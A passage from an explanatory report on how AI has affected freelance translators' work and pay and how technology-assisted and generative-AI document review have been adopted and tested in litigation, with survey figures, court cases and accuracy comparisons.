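| Matched pairs | −9.0% | −29.7% | +6.4% | +66.5% |
| Matched pairs, allowing each occupation its own trend | −6.2% | −24.2% | +4.3% | +46.5% |
| Synthetic control (a weighted blend of designers built to track each occupation before the release) | −5.4% | −15.5% | +3.9% | +23.1% |

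Translators clearly lost work and income, but the 29.7% fall in earnings should not be read as the share of their income that they lost, and the 9.0% fall in jobs is probably too small. Across the whole data set, translators took a translation job in only about one month in five, and the calculation includes the empty months. It uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so the paper must have added a small constant to every figure, normally one job or one dollar. This distorts the results. Suppose 30 out of 100 translators each take one $200 job in a month, and the number then drops to 24. Jobs and income both fall by 20%, but with one added to every figure, the method gives a 4% fall in jobs and a 27% fall in earnings. If the number of web developers taking a $2,000 job rises from 30 to 36 out of 100, earnings rise by 20%, but the method gives 58%.

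The choice of comparison group raises another problem. Qiao, Rui and Xiong repeated the analysis for eleven more occupations, and ten of the 13 they studied in total gained relative to construction designers. Photographers took 24% more jobs. They attribute such gains to ChatGPT helping people whose work needs creativity or contact with clients, but it is hard to see how a text chatbot could have brought photographers that much more work in ten months. Construction designers may have had a bad 2023, perhaps because high interest rates slowed building. If so, the estimates make every occupation look better than it did, understating translators' losses and overstating web developers' gains.

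The timing supports ChatGPT as the cause of translators' losses. Before its release, their number of jobs had tracked the designers'. The gap was 7% in January 2023 and about 12% by September, which Qiao, Rui and Xiong attribute to clients needing time to find out whether ChatGPT was good enough. Where a translator lived made no difference. Unexpectedly, more experienced translators, those who had taken more jobs than the median before the release, lost about 14% of their work, against 4% for the rest. Qiao, Rui and Xiong suggest that experience had stopped being an advantage, or that experienced translators foresaw the decline and left. The second explanation is consistent with translators telling the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing. Measuring jobs in logarithms may also exaggerate the difference, since logarithms respond more to changes among people who take several jobs a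 month.

The fall is much larger in counts of the jobs clients advertise. New translation projects on the main freelance marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's release, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index, cited by the Financial Times. This before-and-after count has no comparison group, so it would include any general slump in online freelancing. But a study by Teutloff and colleagues, described by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, makes a slump an unlikely explanation for at least the first ten months. It covered about three million job posts on one platform up to September 2023. Total demand kept growing, while demand for writing, translation and similar skills fell 20–50% below its earlier trend, with the largest fall for short jobs.

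The Online Labour Index figure also runs a year longer than Qiao, Rui and Xiong's data, and the gap in their data was still widening through most of 2023. Another study in the same review, by Liu and colleagues, found that writing and translation jobs disappeared faster than freelancers left the platform, so those who stayed faced more competition for each job. It found the sharpest falls in high-volume and lower-quality work. Some freelancers did well by moving into services that complement AI.

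### The inflection point theory

Qiao, Rui and Xiong propose a theory for why ChatGPT hurt translators but helped web developers. They argue that AI helps workers in an occupation up to a threshold, which they call the inflection point, and harms them after it. Translation had passed its inflection point when ChatGPT arrived, but web development had not.

Their model has *n* freelancers selling the same service. AI can do a share *a* of the tasks in each job, from 0 to 1. A job costs a freelancer *c* in time and effort without AI, and (1 − *a*)*c* with it. Clients' demand is S(*a*), which falls as AI improves, because more of them decide to use the AI themselves. The price is S(*a*) − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total number of jobs sold and *b* is how much each extra job lowers the price. Each freelancer chooses how many jobs to do, given what the others do, and each ends up with

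jobs per freelancer = [S(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] ÷ [*b*(*n* + 1)]

A small improvement in AI thus saves the freelancer *c* per unit of *a* but lowers demand by the slope of S. Freelancers gain as long as the saving exceeds the loss of demand. Qiao, Rui and Xiong assume that clients leave slowly at first and then faster, as they recommend AI to each other, share know-how and buy specialised software. There is therefore one point beyond which the loss of demand exceeds the saving.

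With invented numbers, let S(*a*) = 100 − 60*a*², *c* = 60, *b* = 1 and *n* = 4. Without AI, each freelancer does 8 jobs at a price of 68 and a cost of 60 per job, for a profit of 64. When AI can do half of the tasks, the price is 41 and the cost 30, and each freelancer does 11 jobs for a profit of 121, the highest possible here. When AI can do everything, the price is 8, and each freelancer is back to 8 jobs and a profit of 64. Income before costs peaks when AI does about 15% of the tasks, then falls even while profit is still rising. A fall in the number of jobs is therefore a sign that an occupation has passed its threshold, but a fall in earnings alone is not. Translators' jobs and earnings both fell.

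According to the theory, an occupation that has lost work from one improvement in AI can't gain from the next. To test this, Qiao, Rui and Xiong estimated the effects of ChatGPT's first release and of GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, for all 13 occupations. None lost first and gained afterwards. Four (information security, financial planning, online community management and contract law) gained from the first release and then slipped back. They conclude that GPT-4 carried those four past the threshold beyond which improvements in AI reduce an occupation's work.

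The support for this is thin. Only three occupations lost work after the first release, so only three could have contradicted the rule, and one of them, language tutoring and interpretation, showed no statistically clear effect from either release. In the four occupations that supposedly crossed the threshold, the setbacks after GPT-4 were small, and only two were distinguishable from zero even by a lenient standard. GPT-4 was also a modest test, because OpenAI at first offered it in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers. Qiao, Rui and Xiong acknowledge that their theory doesn't show where an occupation's threshold lies, so nobody can use it to predict when a given occupation will start losing work.

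Translation's history also suggests that one occupation can have more than one threshold at which AI starts taking work. Routine translation was losing work to Google's neural system by 2016–17, but transcreation lost none until ChatGPT. The slower job growth that Llanos-Paredes and Frey found began before 2016–17. Translators' prospects have depended on the kind of text they work on, which the average for the occupation doesn't show.

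### Official employment and pay

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 68,200 interpreters and translators in 2016 and expected 80,300 by 2026, Slator reported. Employment was on track to meet that forecast in 2023, when the count reached 78,300. It then fell to 75,300 in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends*, and to 73,900 in 2025, the latest BLS figure. The agency now projects 2% growth from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. That would bring the total to 75,400, fewer than in 2023. These figures come from successive editions of the agency's occupational handbook, not one continuous series, so revisions may account for part of the change.

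Translators' pay has slipped relative to other workers'. In 2016 the median interpreter or translator earned $46,120, about 25% more than the median American employee. In 2025 the median for interpreters and translators was $60,170, about 18% more. If it had risen as fast as the median for all employees, it would have been about $63,500. The Financial Times reports that translators' typical wages are now consistently below the average for the whole economy, for the first time. Both comparisons can be true, because a small number of very high salaries pulls the average for all workers well above the median.

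Sources disagree about when translators' prospects began to worsen. The Financial Times reports that growth in the number of translators "slowed to a crawl" around 2010, as Google Translate spread, and that relative pay peaked at about the same time. But in June 2024 Michigan Public reported that AI had not yet caused mass job losses among translators, and it put growth between 2008 and 2018 at 49.4%, more than twice the BLS forecast. Part of the difference may be growth in freelancing, since the Financial Times figures leave out the self-employed. It is also possible that most of the growth came in the first few years of that period. The estimate by Llanos-Paredes and Frey is compatible with either account, because it concerns the difference between places and not the national total.

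The date when jobs or pay visibly changed, the last of the four dates in each case, therefore depends on the measure. It is around 2010 for relative pay, 2016 or 2017 for routine jobs on a freelance marketplace, and 2024 for the total number of US jobs.

### Freelancers, interpreters and people who moved on

Statistics on employees miss most of the recent fall in the number of interpreters and translators. According to BLS figures, 32% of them were self-employed in 2023 and 28% in 2025, or about 25,100 people and then 20,700. The whole occupation shrank by the same amount, roughly 4,400, while the number of employees stayed at about 53,200. Within the limits of rounding, the self-employed therefore account for the entire decline. The official pay figures also leave them out, so the median of $60,170 would not reflect a 40% cut in a freelancer's rate after her agency moved to post-editing.

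According to an article from Brookings, an American research institute, the loss would affect freelancers first. An employee's contract covers a mixture of tasks, including meetings and dealing with clients, that AI can't yet take over as a whole, while a client who hires a freelancer for one document can use AI for the entire job. The agency's count of the self-employed may still overstate how much work they have, since it can include a freelancer who now translates ten hours a week instead of forty.

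The official count combines translators with interpreters, but the BLS handbook describes different prospects for them. The BLS says AI is making translators and localisation specialists, who adapt products for other countries, more efficient. It expects demand for sign language interpreters to grow as more people use video relay services for phone calls, and a more diverse population to need both translators and interpreters. If interpreters' jobs are growing, translators have lost more jobs than the total indicates. The 28,000 missing jobs also cover both groups, although a 2010 phone app could replace few courtroom or hospital interpreters.

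The handbook's breakdown by employer partly separates translators from interpreters, and it does not show the pattern that displacement of translators would predict. Between 2023 and 2025, jobs in schools and colleges, which often need interpreters for parents and deaf students, fell from about 14,100 to 11,100. Jobs in professional and technical services, which include translation agencies, rose from about 20,400 to 22,200. Some of that increase may be in interpreting, since agencies supply interpreters too, and some agencies may have hired staff to run translation software. The fall at schools probably has causes other than translation software, such as budgets.

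Data from freelance platforms separate translators from interpreters only slightly better. In the study by Qiao, Rui and Xiong, language tutors and interpreters, whom the platform groups together, took about 7% fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release, but their earnings did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Clients filled about 18% fewer jobs in the category, compared with 24% fewer in professional writing. Some of that drop is probably in tutoring, since a chatbot can correct a learner's Spanish. The figures end in October 2023, before live speech translation by AI had improved much, so they are a poor guide to interpreters' situation now.

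The official number of translators also falls when people move to other jobs in the language industry. A translator who becomes a localisation engineer, for example, may be better paid than before. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a market in which low-value translation is under threat, while technology jobs in the language industry look healthy and linguists qualify for a growing range of them. Nobody has measured how many translators have moved into these jobs, but a study could follow the European freelancers who were thinking of leaving the profession in 2025.

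## Technology-assisted review in lawsuits since 2012

Litigation lawyers changed their habits much more slowly than freelance translators, who lost work within months of ChatGPT's release. By 2011, lawyers had evidence that software could help them find the relevant documents in a large lawsuit at least as well as a full manual review, while people read only about 2% of the collection. A US court approved the method in 2012, but in 2026 only about a third of respondents to a specialist survey used it in most of their cases.

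### Keyword search and the cost of reading

Before technology-assisted review, lawyers answered the other side's request for documents by searching the client's emails and files for terms such as "stock" within two words of "option". People then opened every document the search had caught and marked whether it was relevant and whether it was privileged. Lawyers may hold back privileged documents, such as their confidential advice to the client. Hampton and Song (2018) describe keyword searching as the profession's traditional gold standard in *Long Live Predictive Coding*.

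Lawyers had little idea how much the searches missed. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested this on the defence of a large corporate lawsuit, with just under 40,000 documents in an IBM search system. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers, who had said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had not retrieved, and the lawyers judged their relevance without knowing where they came from.

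Recall, the share of relevant documents that the searches found, averaged 20% across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored. Precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, averaged 79%. This probably explains the lawyers' confidence, because they saw mostly relevant documents and none of the ones the searches had missed. If anything, the 20% is too high, because Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of the database where they expected to find relevant documents. When the lawyers ran five of the searches themselves, they did not do significantly better than the paralegals.

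Blair and Maron thought the searches missed documents because searchers had to guess the exact words used in them. Salton (1986), an information-retrieval researcher, replied that the searchers could have found more by broadening their terms, for instance with synonyms, and accepting more irrelevant results. He was probably right, but lawyers who believed they had already found 75% of the relevant documents had no reason to try.

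Email later made document review very expensive. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), by the American research institute RAND, collected costs from 57 cases at eight very large companies. Review typically accounted for 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, processing for 19% and collection for 8%. Outside law firms received about 70% of the money. The companies were not a representative sample, but RAND's arithmetic on reading speed applies to anyone. The fastest rate anyone claimed was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. In that time, a speed reader can skim about a page and a half and understand half of it.

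Manual review was also inconsistent. In an experiment that RAND describes, seven teams of lawyers with similar training and the same instructions reviewed the same 28,000 documents, grouped into 12,000 families. One team marked 23% of the families relevant and another 54%.

### How the method works

Technology-assisted review, or predictive coding, replaces most of the reading with a classifier, which is software that learns from lawyers' decisions how likely each document is to be relevant. The original version has seven steps:

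1. **Collect.** The lawyers gather the files and remove duplicates.
2. **Code a training sample.** Lawyers who know the case well read a sample, often called the seed set, and mark each document relevant or irrelevant.
3. **Train the classifier.** The software learns which words go with a "relevant" mark, and sometimes which senders, recipients and dates. It makes predictions on further documents, the lawyers correct them, and the cycle repeats until the predictions are good enough.
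4. **Rank.** The classifier scores every document in the collection.
5. **Review from the top.** People read the highest-scoring documents and check them for relevance and privilege. Predictive coding has not proved very reliable at recognising privilege, so lawyers are reluctant to skip this reading.
6. **Stop.** The lawyers stop when the next documents contain too few relevant ones to justify reading them.
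7. **Sample the discarded pile.** They read a random sample of the documents nobody has opened and estimate how many relevant ones they have missed.

Lawyers may end the training in step 3 when the software agrees with them on a set share of documents, and Hampton and Song give 95% as an example. A high agreement rate can be misleading, though. If only 5% of a collection is relevant, a classifier that marked every document irrelevant would agree with the lawyers 95% of the time but find none of the relevant ones. Lawyers can detect this failure by measuring recall and precision.

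The newer version, continuous active learning, has no separate training stage. After each decision by a reviewer, the classifier re-ranks the remaining documents and offers the one most likely to be relevant. A classifier trained only once learns just what the lawyers knew at the start, whereas a continuously trained one can adapt when they discover halfway through that a different project or manager matters. Cormack and Grossman (2014) compared three ways of training a classifier, using a simulated reviewer on eight tasks, and found the continuous method effective. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) reduced the set-up to a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document.

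### A worked example

In an invented collection of 1,000,000 documents, 50,000 are relevant. The lawyers read the 80,000 top-ranked documents and find 40,000 relevant ones.

recall = 40,000 ÷ 50,000 = 80%

precision = 40,000 ÷ 80,000 = 50%

At 50 documents an hour, the reading takes 1,600 hours, compared with 20,000 for the whole collection. This 92% saving overstates the usual benefit, because lawyers seldom read whole collections. If keywords had first cut the million documents to 200,000, the old workflow would have taken 4,000 hours and the saving would be 60%. But the keywords would also have removed some relevant documents.

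The discarded pile of 920,000 documents contains 10,000 relevant ones, about 1.1%. The lawyers don't know this, so they read a random sample of 1,500, which takes 30 hours. They should expect to find about 16 relevant documents, but by chance they might find 9 or 24. With 9 they would estimate recall at 88%, and with 24 they would estimate it at 73%. They can use a sample of this size to distinguish a good search from a bad one, but not 80% recall from 75%.

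A low rate of relevant documents in the discarded pile is not enough to show that a search went well. If the 80,000 documents had included only 2,500 relevant ones and the pile still held 10,000, the rate in the pile would again be 1.1%, but recall would be 20%, as low as in Blair and Maron's test.

Each further gain in recall takes more review time. If one in ten of the next documents is relevant, raising recall from 80% to 90% means reading another 50,000 documents. That takes 1,000 hours and finds 5,000 relevant documents, whereas finding the first 40,000 took 1,600 hours. US rules require a response to be complete but also require its cost to be proportionate to what is at stake, so where to stop is partly a legal judgement.

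### Grossman and Cormack's comparison

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the best-known evidence for the method. Maura Grossman, a litigation lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, used data from a 2009 competition run by a US government standards agency. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, to answer invented requests for documents. For each request, a senior lawyer defined what counted as relevant.

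To score the teams, the organisers had law students or professional reviewers judge a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Teams could appeal against these judgements, and the senior lawyer had the final word. Grossman and Cormack's idea was to treat the first judgements as a manual review and score them against the final answers too. They compared this with the work of two teams, the search firm H5 and Cormack's own university, on five requests:

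| Request | Recall, technology-assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, technology-assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
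| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The software-assisted teams read an average of 15,521 documents per request, or 1.9% of the collection. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, although the software-assisted teams had much higher recall on two requests. The difference in average precision was very large.

The precision gap partly reflects how few documents were relevant, only about 0.3% of the collection on the first request. At that rate, a reviewer who wrongly marks about 4% of the irrelevant documents produces 19 false hits for every correct one, so even work that looks careful can have a precision of 5%. Lawyers who had first filtered the collection with keywords would have had far fewer irrelevant documents to misjudge. The study compares the software with reading everything, and a comparison with keyword filtering followed by reading would probably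 have been closer.

Grossman and Cormack considered only two of the eleven teams, the ones they thought most likely to beat manual review. Their results held after they adjusted their significance tests for this choice. Still, the study shows what technology-assisted review can do in expert hands, and a law firm buying an ordinary product can't assume the same performance. H5 relied on large numbers of very narrow search queries rather than a trained classifier. The study's evidence for predictive coding in the strict sense therefore comes from Waterloo's four requests, and Waterloo's people read every document they submitted.

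The manual review was also artificial, since nobody read the whole collection and the results were extrapolated from samples. Grossman and Cormack argue that this favoured the manual reviewers, whose samples had a higher proportion of relevant documents than the collection and who had more detailed guidelines. But the teams could consult the senior lawyer who would later rule on their appeals. A law firm would also usually check some of its reviewers' decisions before relying on them.

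Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that the manual reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They classed 65% as plain mistakes, such as an email about "shredding" that a reviewer had marked irrelevant to a request about destroying documents. They thought only 4% were open to debate. This was their own judgement, and one of them had competed in the comparison, but the examples they print are hard to dispute.

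Other evidence points the same way, though less strongly. Grossman and Cormack describe a study by Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot in which two teams of people and two software providers re-reviewed documents from Verizon's merger with MCI. The two teams found 49% and 53% of the documents the companies had originally handed over, and the software found 46% and 53%. The software was somewhat more precise, but the original selection was a doubtful standard. The two human teams agreed on only 28% of the documents that either had marked relevant. According to the software company CloudNine, the organisers of the government trials concluded that several teams between 2008 and 2011 had achieved recall about as high as anyone could reasonably measure. A well-run technology-assisted review was probably at least as good as having people read every document, and much cheaper.

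### What the courts accepted

RAND found no publicised case before 2012 in which a named party had used predictive coding. That changed in February 2012 with *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, in a federal court in New York. Both sides had agreed to use predictive coding and were arguing over the details. Judge Andrew Peck wrote that the method "now can be considered judicially-approved for use in appropriate cases". He did not require its use or endorse the same procedure for other cases.

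In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Peck went further and called it settled law that courts will let a party use technology-assisted review on its own documents. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), Hyles wanted the city to use the method, but the city preferred keywords, and Peck declined to require it. American courts generally hold that the party with the documents is best placed to decide how to search them. CloudNine reports that in 2020 a court-appointed official in litigation over Mercedes-Benz emissions also declined to require the method, even though the plaintiffs argued that it gave significantly better results than search terms.

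England's High Court followed in February 2016, when Master Matthews approved predictive coding for about three million documents in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*. Both sides had agreed to its use there too.

Under American court decisions, the party that holds the documents may use technology-assisted review but doesn't have to. The other side, which would benefit from higher recall, can't insist on it, so the choice rests with a party that has a reason to use it mainly if it saves money.

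### How many lawyers use it

The surveys cover different people and questions, so their levels are not comparable, and the changes within each survey are more informative. *ABA Survey Shows Rapid Rise in Predictive Coding* (Nelson, 2012) reports early results from the American Bar Association (ABA), the lawyers' professional body. The ABA's *TECHREPORT 2018* (2018) and a summary of its 2022 survey give later ones. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright surveyed corporate legal departments, and its results appear in CloudNine's *Norton Rose Fulbright's Latest Survey Shows Majority of Companies use TAR* (2015) and its own *2018 Litigation Trends Annual Survey* (2018). ILTA, an association for legal technology, asked organisations about the previous 12 months. *2026 State of the Industry Report Is Out* (2026), from the trade blog eDiscovery Today, gives the latest results of the blog's annual survey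 of specialists.

| Survey | What it measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA, lawyers | Use of predictive coding | 23% (2012) | 19% (2022) |
| Norton Rose Fulbright, legal departments | Use of technology-assisted review | 57% (2015) | 54% (2018) |
| ILTA, organisations | Use in at least one case in 12 months | 62% (2016) | 70% (2017) |
| eDiscovery Today, specialists | Use in all or most cases | 31% (2021) | 34% (2026) |

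None of these figures shows rapid adoption after the courts accepted the method. The ABA's figure even fell to 12% in 2018 before recovering. Some of the reported early use may not have been real, since Nelson remarked in 2012 that few people agreed on what predictive coding was. The ABA's questions or respondents also seem to have changed. The share who said they were unfamiliar with the method rose from 10% in 2018 to 73% in 2022, which can't be a real change in what lawyers knew.

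Large companies adopted technology-assisted review first. In 2015, 79% of the larger companies in the Norton Rose Fulbright survey used it, up from 43% two years earlier. But many companies used it only occasionally. Among users of all sizes, 42% used it in at least half of their matters. These companies made up about a quarter of everyone surveyed.

Doug Austin, who edits eDiscovery Today, reported that the share of specialists using technology-assisted review in all or most cases fell from 31.1% in 2021 to 25.9% in 2022, and suggested that a larger survey had given a more realistic picture. The share was 30.1% in 2024, according to JD Supra's *This Week in eDiscovery*, and 30.8% in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *2025 State of the Industry Report Is Out* (2025). Even these figures are probably too high for the profession as a whole, because people who answer such surveys are interested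 in the subject, and 37% of those in 2026 worked for software or service providers.

Keyword search remains in use alongside technology-assisted review. eDiscovery Today's *Keyword Search Still Used by 95 Percent of Poll Respondents* (2025) reports a poll of 104 webinar attendees. About 72% used technology-assisted review at least sometimes, 24% used only keywords, and nobody relied on technology-assisted review alone.

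Technology-assisted review was usable by 2009, and many large companies were using it by 2013. But in 2026, fourteen years after *Da Silva Moore*, it was still unclear whether the technology had changed most practitioners' work. By then, lawyers were already trying out language models for document review.

### Why adoption was slow

A party that proposes predictive coding may be asked how it trained the classifier, and courts have ruled inconsistently on how much it must disclose and whether its opponent can take part. Hampton and Song describe a 2013 decision that refused to make a company disclose its seed set, and a 2014 decision that barred a party from using the method because it would not disclose its training documents. In another 2014 case, the court ordered a party to let its opponent take an active part in the training. In 2017, a New York court found that the city's training process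 was confidential and not negligent, but still ordered the city to show the other side a sample of the documents the software had rejected.

After he retired, Judge Peck told eDiscovery Today that some requesting parties wanted so much involvement and such complex checks that they discouraged their opponents from using technology-assisted review. Keyword searches rarely face such scrutiny, although Blair and Maron's results suggest that they need it more.

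Disputes with the other side explain why lawyers hesitate to let a classifier decide which documents to hand over, but not why they would hesitate to use one at all. They don't need anyone's consent to rank documents they will read anyway, check their reviewers' work, or sort what the other side has sent them. In the ABA's 2022 survey, 89% of the few lawyers who used predictive coding used it to prioritise documents, as one would expect if lawyers were avoiding these disputes.

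A law firm that bills by the hour loses income when document review takes 1,600 hours instead of 4,000. RAND listed this among the likely barriers to technology-assisted review, and Austin makes the same point. In 2018 legal departments still paid by the hour for about 70% of work. A translation agency could require post-editing and cut the rate because it bought the translator's work, whereas in a lawsuit the firm that sells the hours often also recommends the tool.

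Clients can overrule their lawyers, however, and the largest ones have the most to save. In 2012 the companies RAND studied were already moving the first reading of documents to cheaper vendors, and three years later most large companies in the Norton Rose Fulbright survey were using the software. Billing probably delayed adoption most where clients did not know enough to ask for the software. It explains less well why some companies used the software in some matters and not in others.

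Fear of sanctions may have discouraged lawyers from using technology-assisted review. A US lawyer must certify that a response to a discovery request follows a reasonable inquiry, and a court can treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond. RAND found that few lawyers would want to be the first to defend an unfamiliar method before a judge. That was a good reason for caution in 2011, but a much weaker one after *Rio Tinto*. Yet the share of legal departments using the method was no higher in 2018 than in 2015. The fear may have persisted after the reason for it weakened, particularly in big firms. In the ABA's 2018 survey, 33% of respondents at firms with 500 or more lawyers had concerns about the technology, compared with 5% of those practising alone, though few people from the largest firms took part.

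In 2018, the main reason lawyers gave the ABA for not using technology-assisted review was that their cases were too small to justify the set-up. Of the respondents, 83% worked at firms with fewer than 50 lawyers. The arithmetic supports them. Reading every document in a 5,000-document case takes 100 hours. If the lawyers read 1,000 and discarded 4,000, they would have to sample about 1,100 of the discarded documents to check them as precisely as in the million-document example. They would then have read 42% of the documents. They would also have to pay the vendor and might have to negotiate with the other side. RAND recommended the method mainly for cases at least as large as those it had studied.

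Case size accounts for most of the gap in use between ordinary litigators and large companies, but it does not explain why lawyers ignore technology-assisted review in large cases. Austin cites one in which the defendants faced having 15 reviewers read 225,000 documents, at a cost of $140,000 to $235,000, and nobody seems to have considered the method. Continuous active learning also needs much less set-up than the original version, so small case size should have become a weaker excuse over the past decade, but use among specialists has risen only slightly. In large cases, disputes over disclosure and unfamiliarity with the method are better explanations. Lawyers learn keyword search in law school by using legal research databases, and most believe they understand it.

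## Generative AI in document review since 2023, and reviewers' jobs

Predictive coding learns which documents are relevant from examples a lawyer has marked. Since 2023, lawyers have also been able to write a description of what is relevant, which a large language model applies to each document. This removes the need for the seed set of marked documents, which opposing lawyers had argued over for a decade. It also makes the software's work more like that of contract reviewers, lawyers hired by the project to read documents, who work from written instructions too.

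### Instructions instead of examples

In a large review, the lawyers in charge write a protocol that tells reviewers what counts as relevant. *Beyond the Bar* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains the first published test of a model working from such a protocol in a live case. GPT-4, with instructions that were not tuned to the case, reached 96% recall and 60% precision.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe how the method has settled since then, in an article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026):

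1. **Develop.** Lawyers who know the case write a prompt that names the people, companies and terms involved and says what makes a document relevant. They run it on a small, varied sample, read the model's labels and reasons, and rewrite whatever misled it.
2. **Validate.** They run the prompt on a random sample of about 1,000 documents, which lawyers also code without seeing the model's labels. If recall or precision is too low, they go back to the wording.
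3. **Apply.** The model labels every document and gives a reason, usually with quotations from the text.
4. **Check.** People read samples from each category, plus any documents the model found doubtful, and estimate recall again at the end.

Lawyers pay for most of a classifier's training before they learn how well it works, but with generative AI they can find out by paying only for the review of a sample. The model's written reasons for its labels also help them see which phrase in the prompt caused an error. But Ahmadia and colleagues warn that a reason may not reflect how the model reached its label, and that fluent reasons can make reviewers too trusting. They also advise lawyers to validate again whenever the software company updates the underlying model.

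Set-up time depends on what the lawyers ask for. In one 2026 study, described below, the lawyers wrote a relevance prompt from an existing protocol and needed only two test rounds of 50 documents. Emory (2025), in *Case Study*, sorted documents by legal issue and had an expert choose 10 to 15 test examples per issue. eDiscovery Today's *Effectively Organizing Documents with GenAI* (2025) quotes her conclusion that the early work on prompts "can be substantial", especially with several issues.

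Setting up a privilege review takes longer still, because someone has to tell the model who the lawyers are and whom they advised. For about 500,000 documents, this preparation took a lawyer at the American firm Arnold & Porter (2026) close to two weeks, about as long as training a classifier. The firm thought it worthwhile because the model gave more useful information than a classifier would. The new method saves work mainly in the reading that follows the set-up.

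### How accurate the labels are

The most detailed published test is by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*. They are lawyers at Redgrave, a firm that specialises in electronic discovery. They took a closed case in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena, and ran a sample of 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files through aiR for Review, a tool made by the software company Relativity. Two lawyers who had led the original review then divided the sample and decided which documents were relevant, without deferring to the model or to the first reviewers.

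| Model's label | Documents | Relevant, according to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

If only documents labeled "relevant" count as found, recall is 469 ÷ 559, or 83.9%, and precision is 469 ÷ 554, or 84.7%. These are the figures in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy; an earlier draft gave 89% recall and 85% precision. Most of the documents the model missed were in the borderline group. If people had read the 368 borderline documents, 23% of the sample, and made no mistakes, recall would have risen to 96% and precision to 86%.

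The model did less well at sorting documents by issue. Its tags differed from the original reviewers' on at least one of ten issues for 380 of the 1,600 documents. The two senior lawyers sided entirely with the model on 167 of these, entirely with the reviewers on 126, and partly with each on 87. One issue concerned only the year 2023. The model found every relevant document for that issue, but only 18% of the documents it tagged were relevant, because the tool processed each document's text without its date. It also did badly on spreadsheets and charts. Keeling and colleagues gave up on one type of industry working paper after a sample of 50, because the tool had no access to the cover pages that gave the papers their context and could not detect whether a box on a checklist was ticked.

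These results come from one case, and they probably underestimate what current models can do with plain text because the study used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The results for dates and checkboxes may still hold, since a better model doesn't help if the software never passes that information to it. The study also excluded about 6% of the documents, mostly because they had too little or too much text.

### The comparison with technology-assisted review

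An 84% recall rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the older method would have done on the same documents. Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the 2011 comparison of software with manual review, wrote with colleagues in November 2024 that nobody had yet shown language models to be better than the best technology-assisted review.

In June 2026 Redgrave published a direct comparison on 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A document was relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for federal rules on marketing controlled drugs, so merely mentioning opioid sales was not enough. One lawyer ran aiR for Review. A 24-person team reviewed the same collection with active learning, the continuously trained kind of classifier. The review company that took part describes its role as helping to establish a real-world baseline,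 in Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). An expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result. Keeling reports the outcome in an article for Conventus Law:

| | Generative AI | Active learning with 24 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Relevant share of the discarded pile | 1% | 3% |
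| Lawyers' hours | 18 | 1,123 |

The hours imply a saving of 98%, but they don't include any later reading of the flagged documents. The expert found 73 relevant documents in his sample, or about 7%. Combined with the percentages, that rate implies that the model flagged roughly 10,000 documents and the team about 5,400. If lawyers then read everything flagged, at 50 documents an hour, the totals would be about 218 hours with the model and 1,231 without it, a saving of 82%.

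The difference in recall is too large to be chance, although with only 73 relevant documents each figure is uncertain by about ten points. It is less clear that the model beat active learning itself, because the team's 64% is below the 70–75% that Keeling and colleagues call the accepted standard and the 77% that software-assisted teams averaged in 2011. Reviewers seem to have caused much of the shortfall by marking relevant documents as irrelevant. Ahmadia and colleagues cite another study, by Omrani and colleagues, in which human reviewers found about 55% of the relevant documents and a generative system found 96%.

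In *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, Cameron discusses the team's quality check. The team followed standard practice by sampling the documents it had set aside, and the check indicated that it had found 100% of the relevant documents. This kind of check misses documents that a reviewer has wrongly marked irrelevant, because they become training examples and leave the pool being sampled. Lawyers who have relied on such checks since 2012 may have missed more relevant documents than they knew. The remedy is to sample the whole collection, including documents that people have already read.

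Cameron also doubts that the expert's coding is a reliable standard. After his blind coding, the expert looked again at 151 documents that the model had marked relevant and he had not, this time reading the model's reasons. He changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Either he had missed about 12% of the relevant documents or the model's reasons had wrongly persuaded him on some of them, and without a second expert nobody can tell which. Redgrave did not test whether the model's reasons could have changed his mind about documents he had marked relevant.

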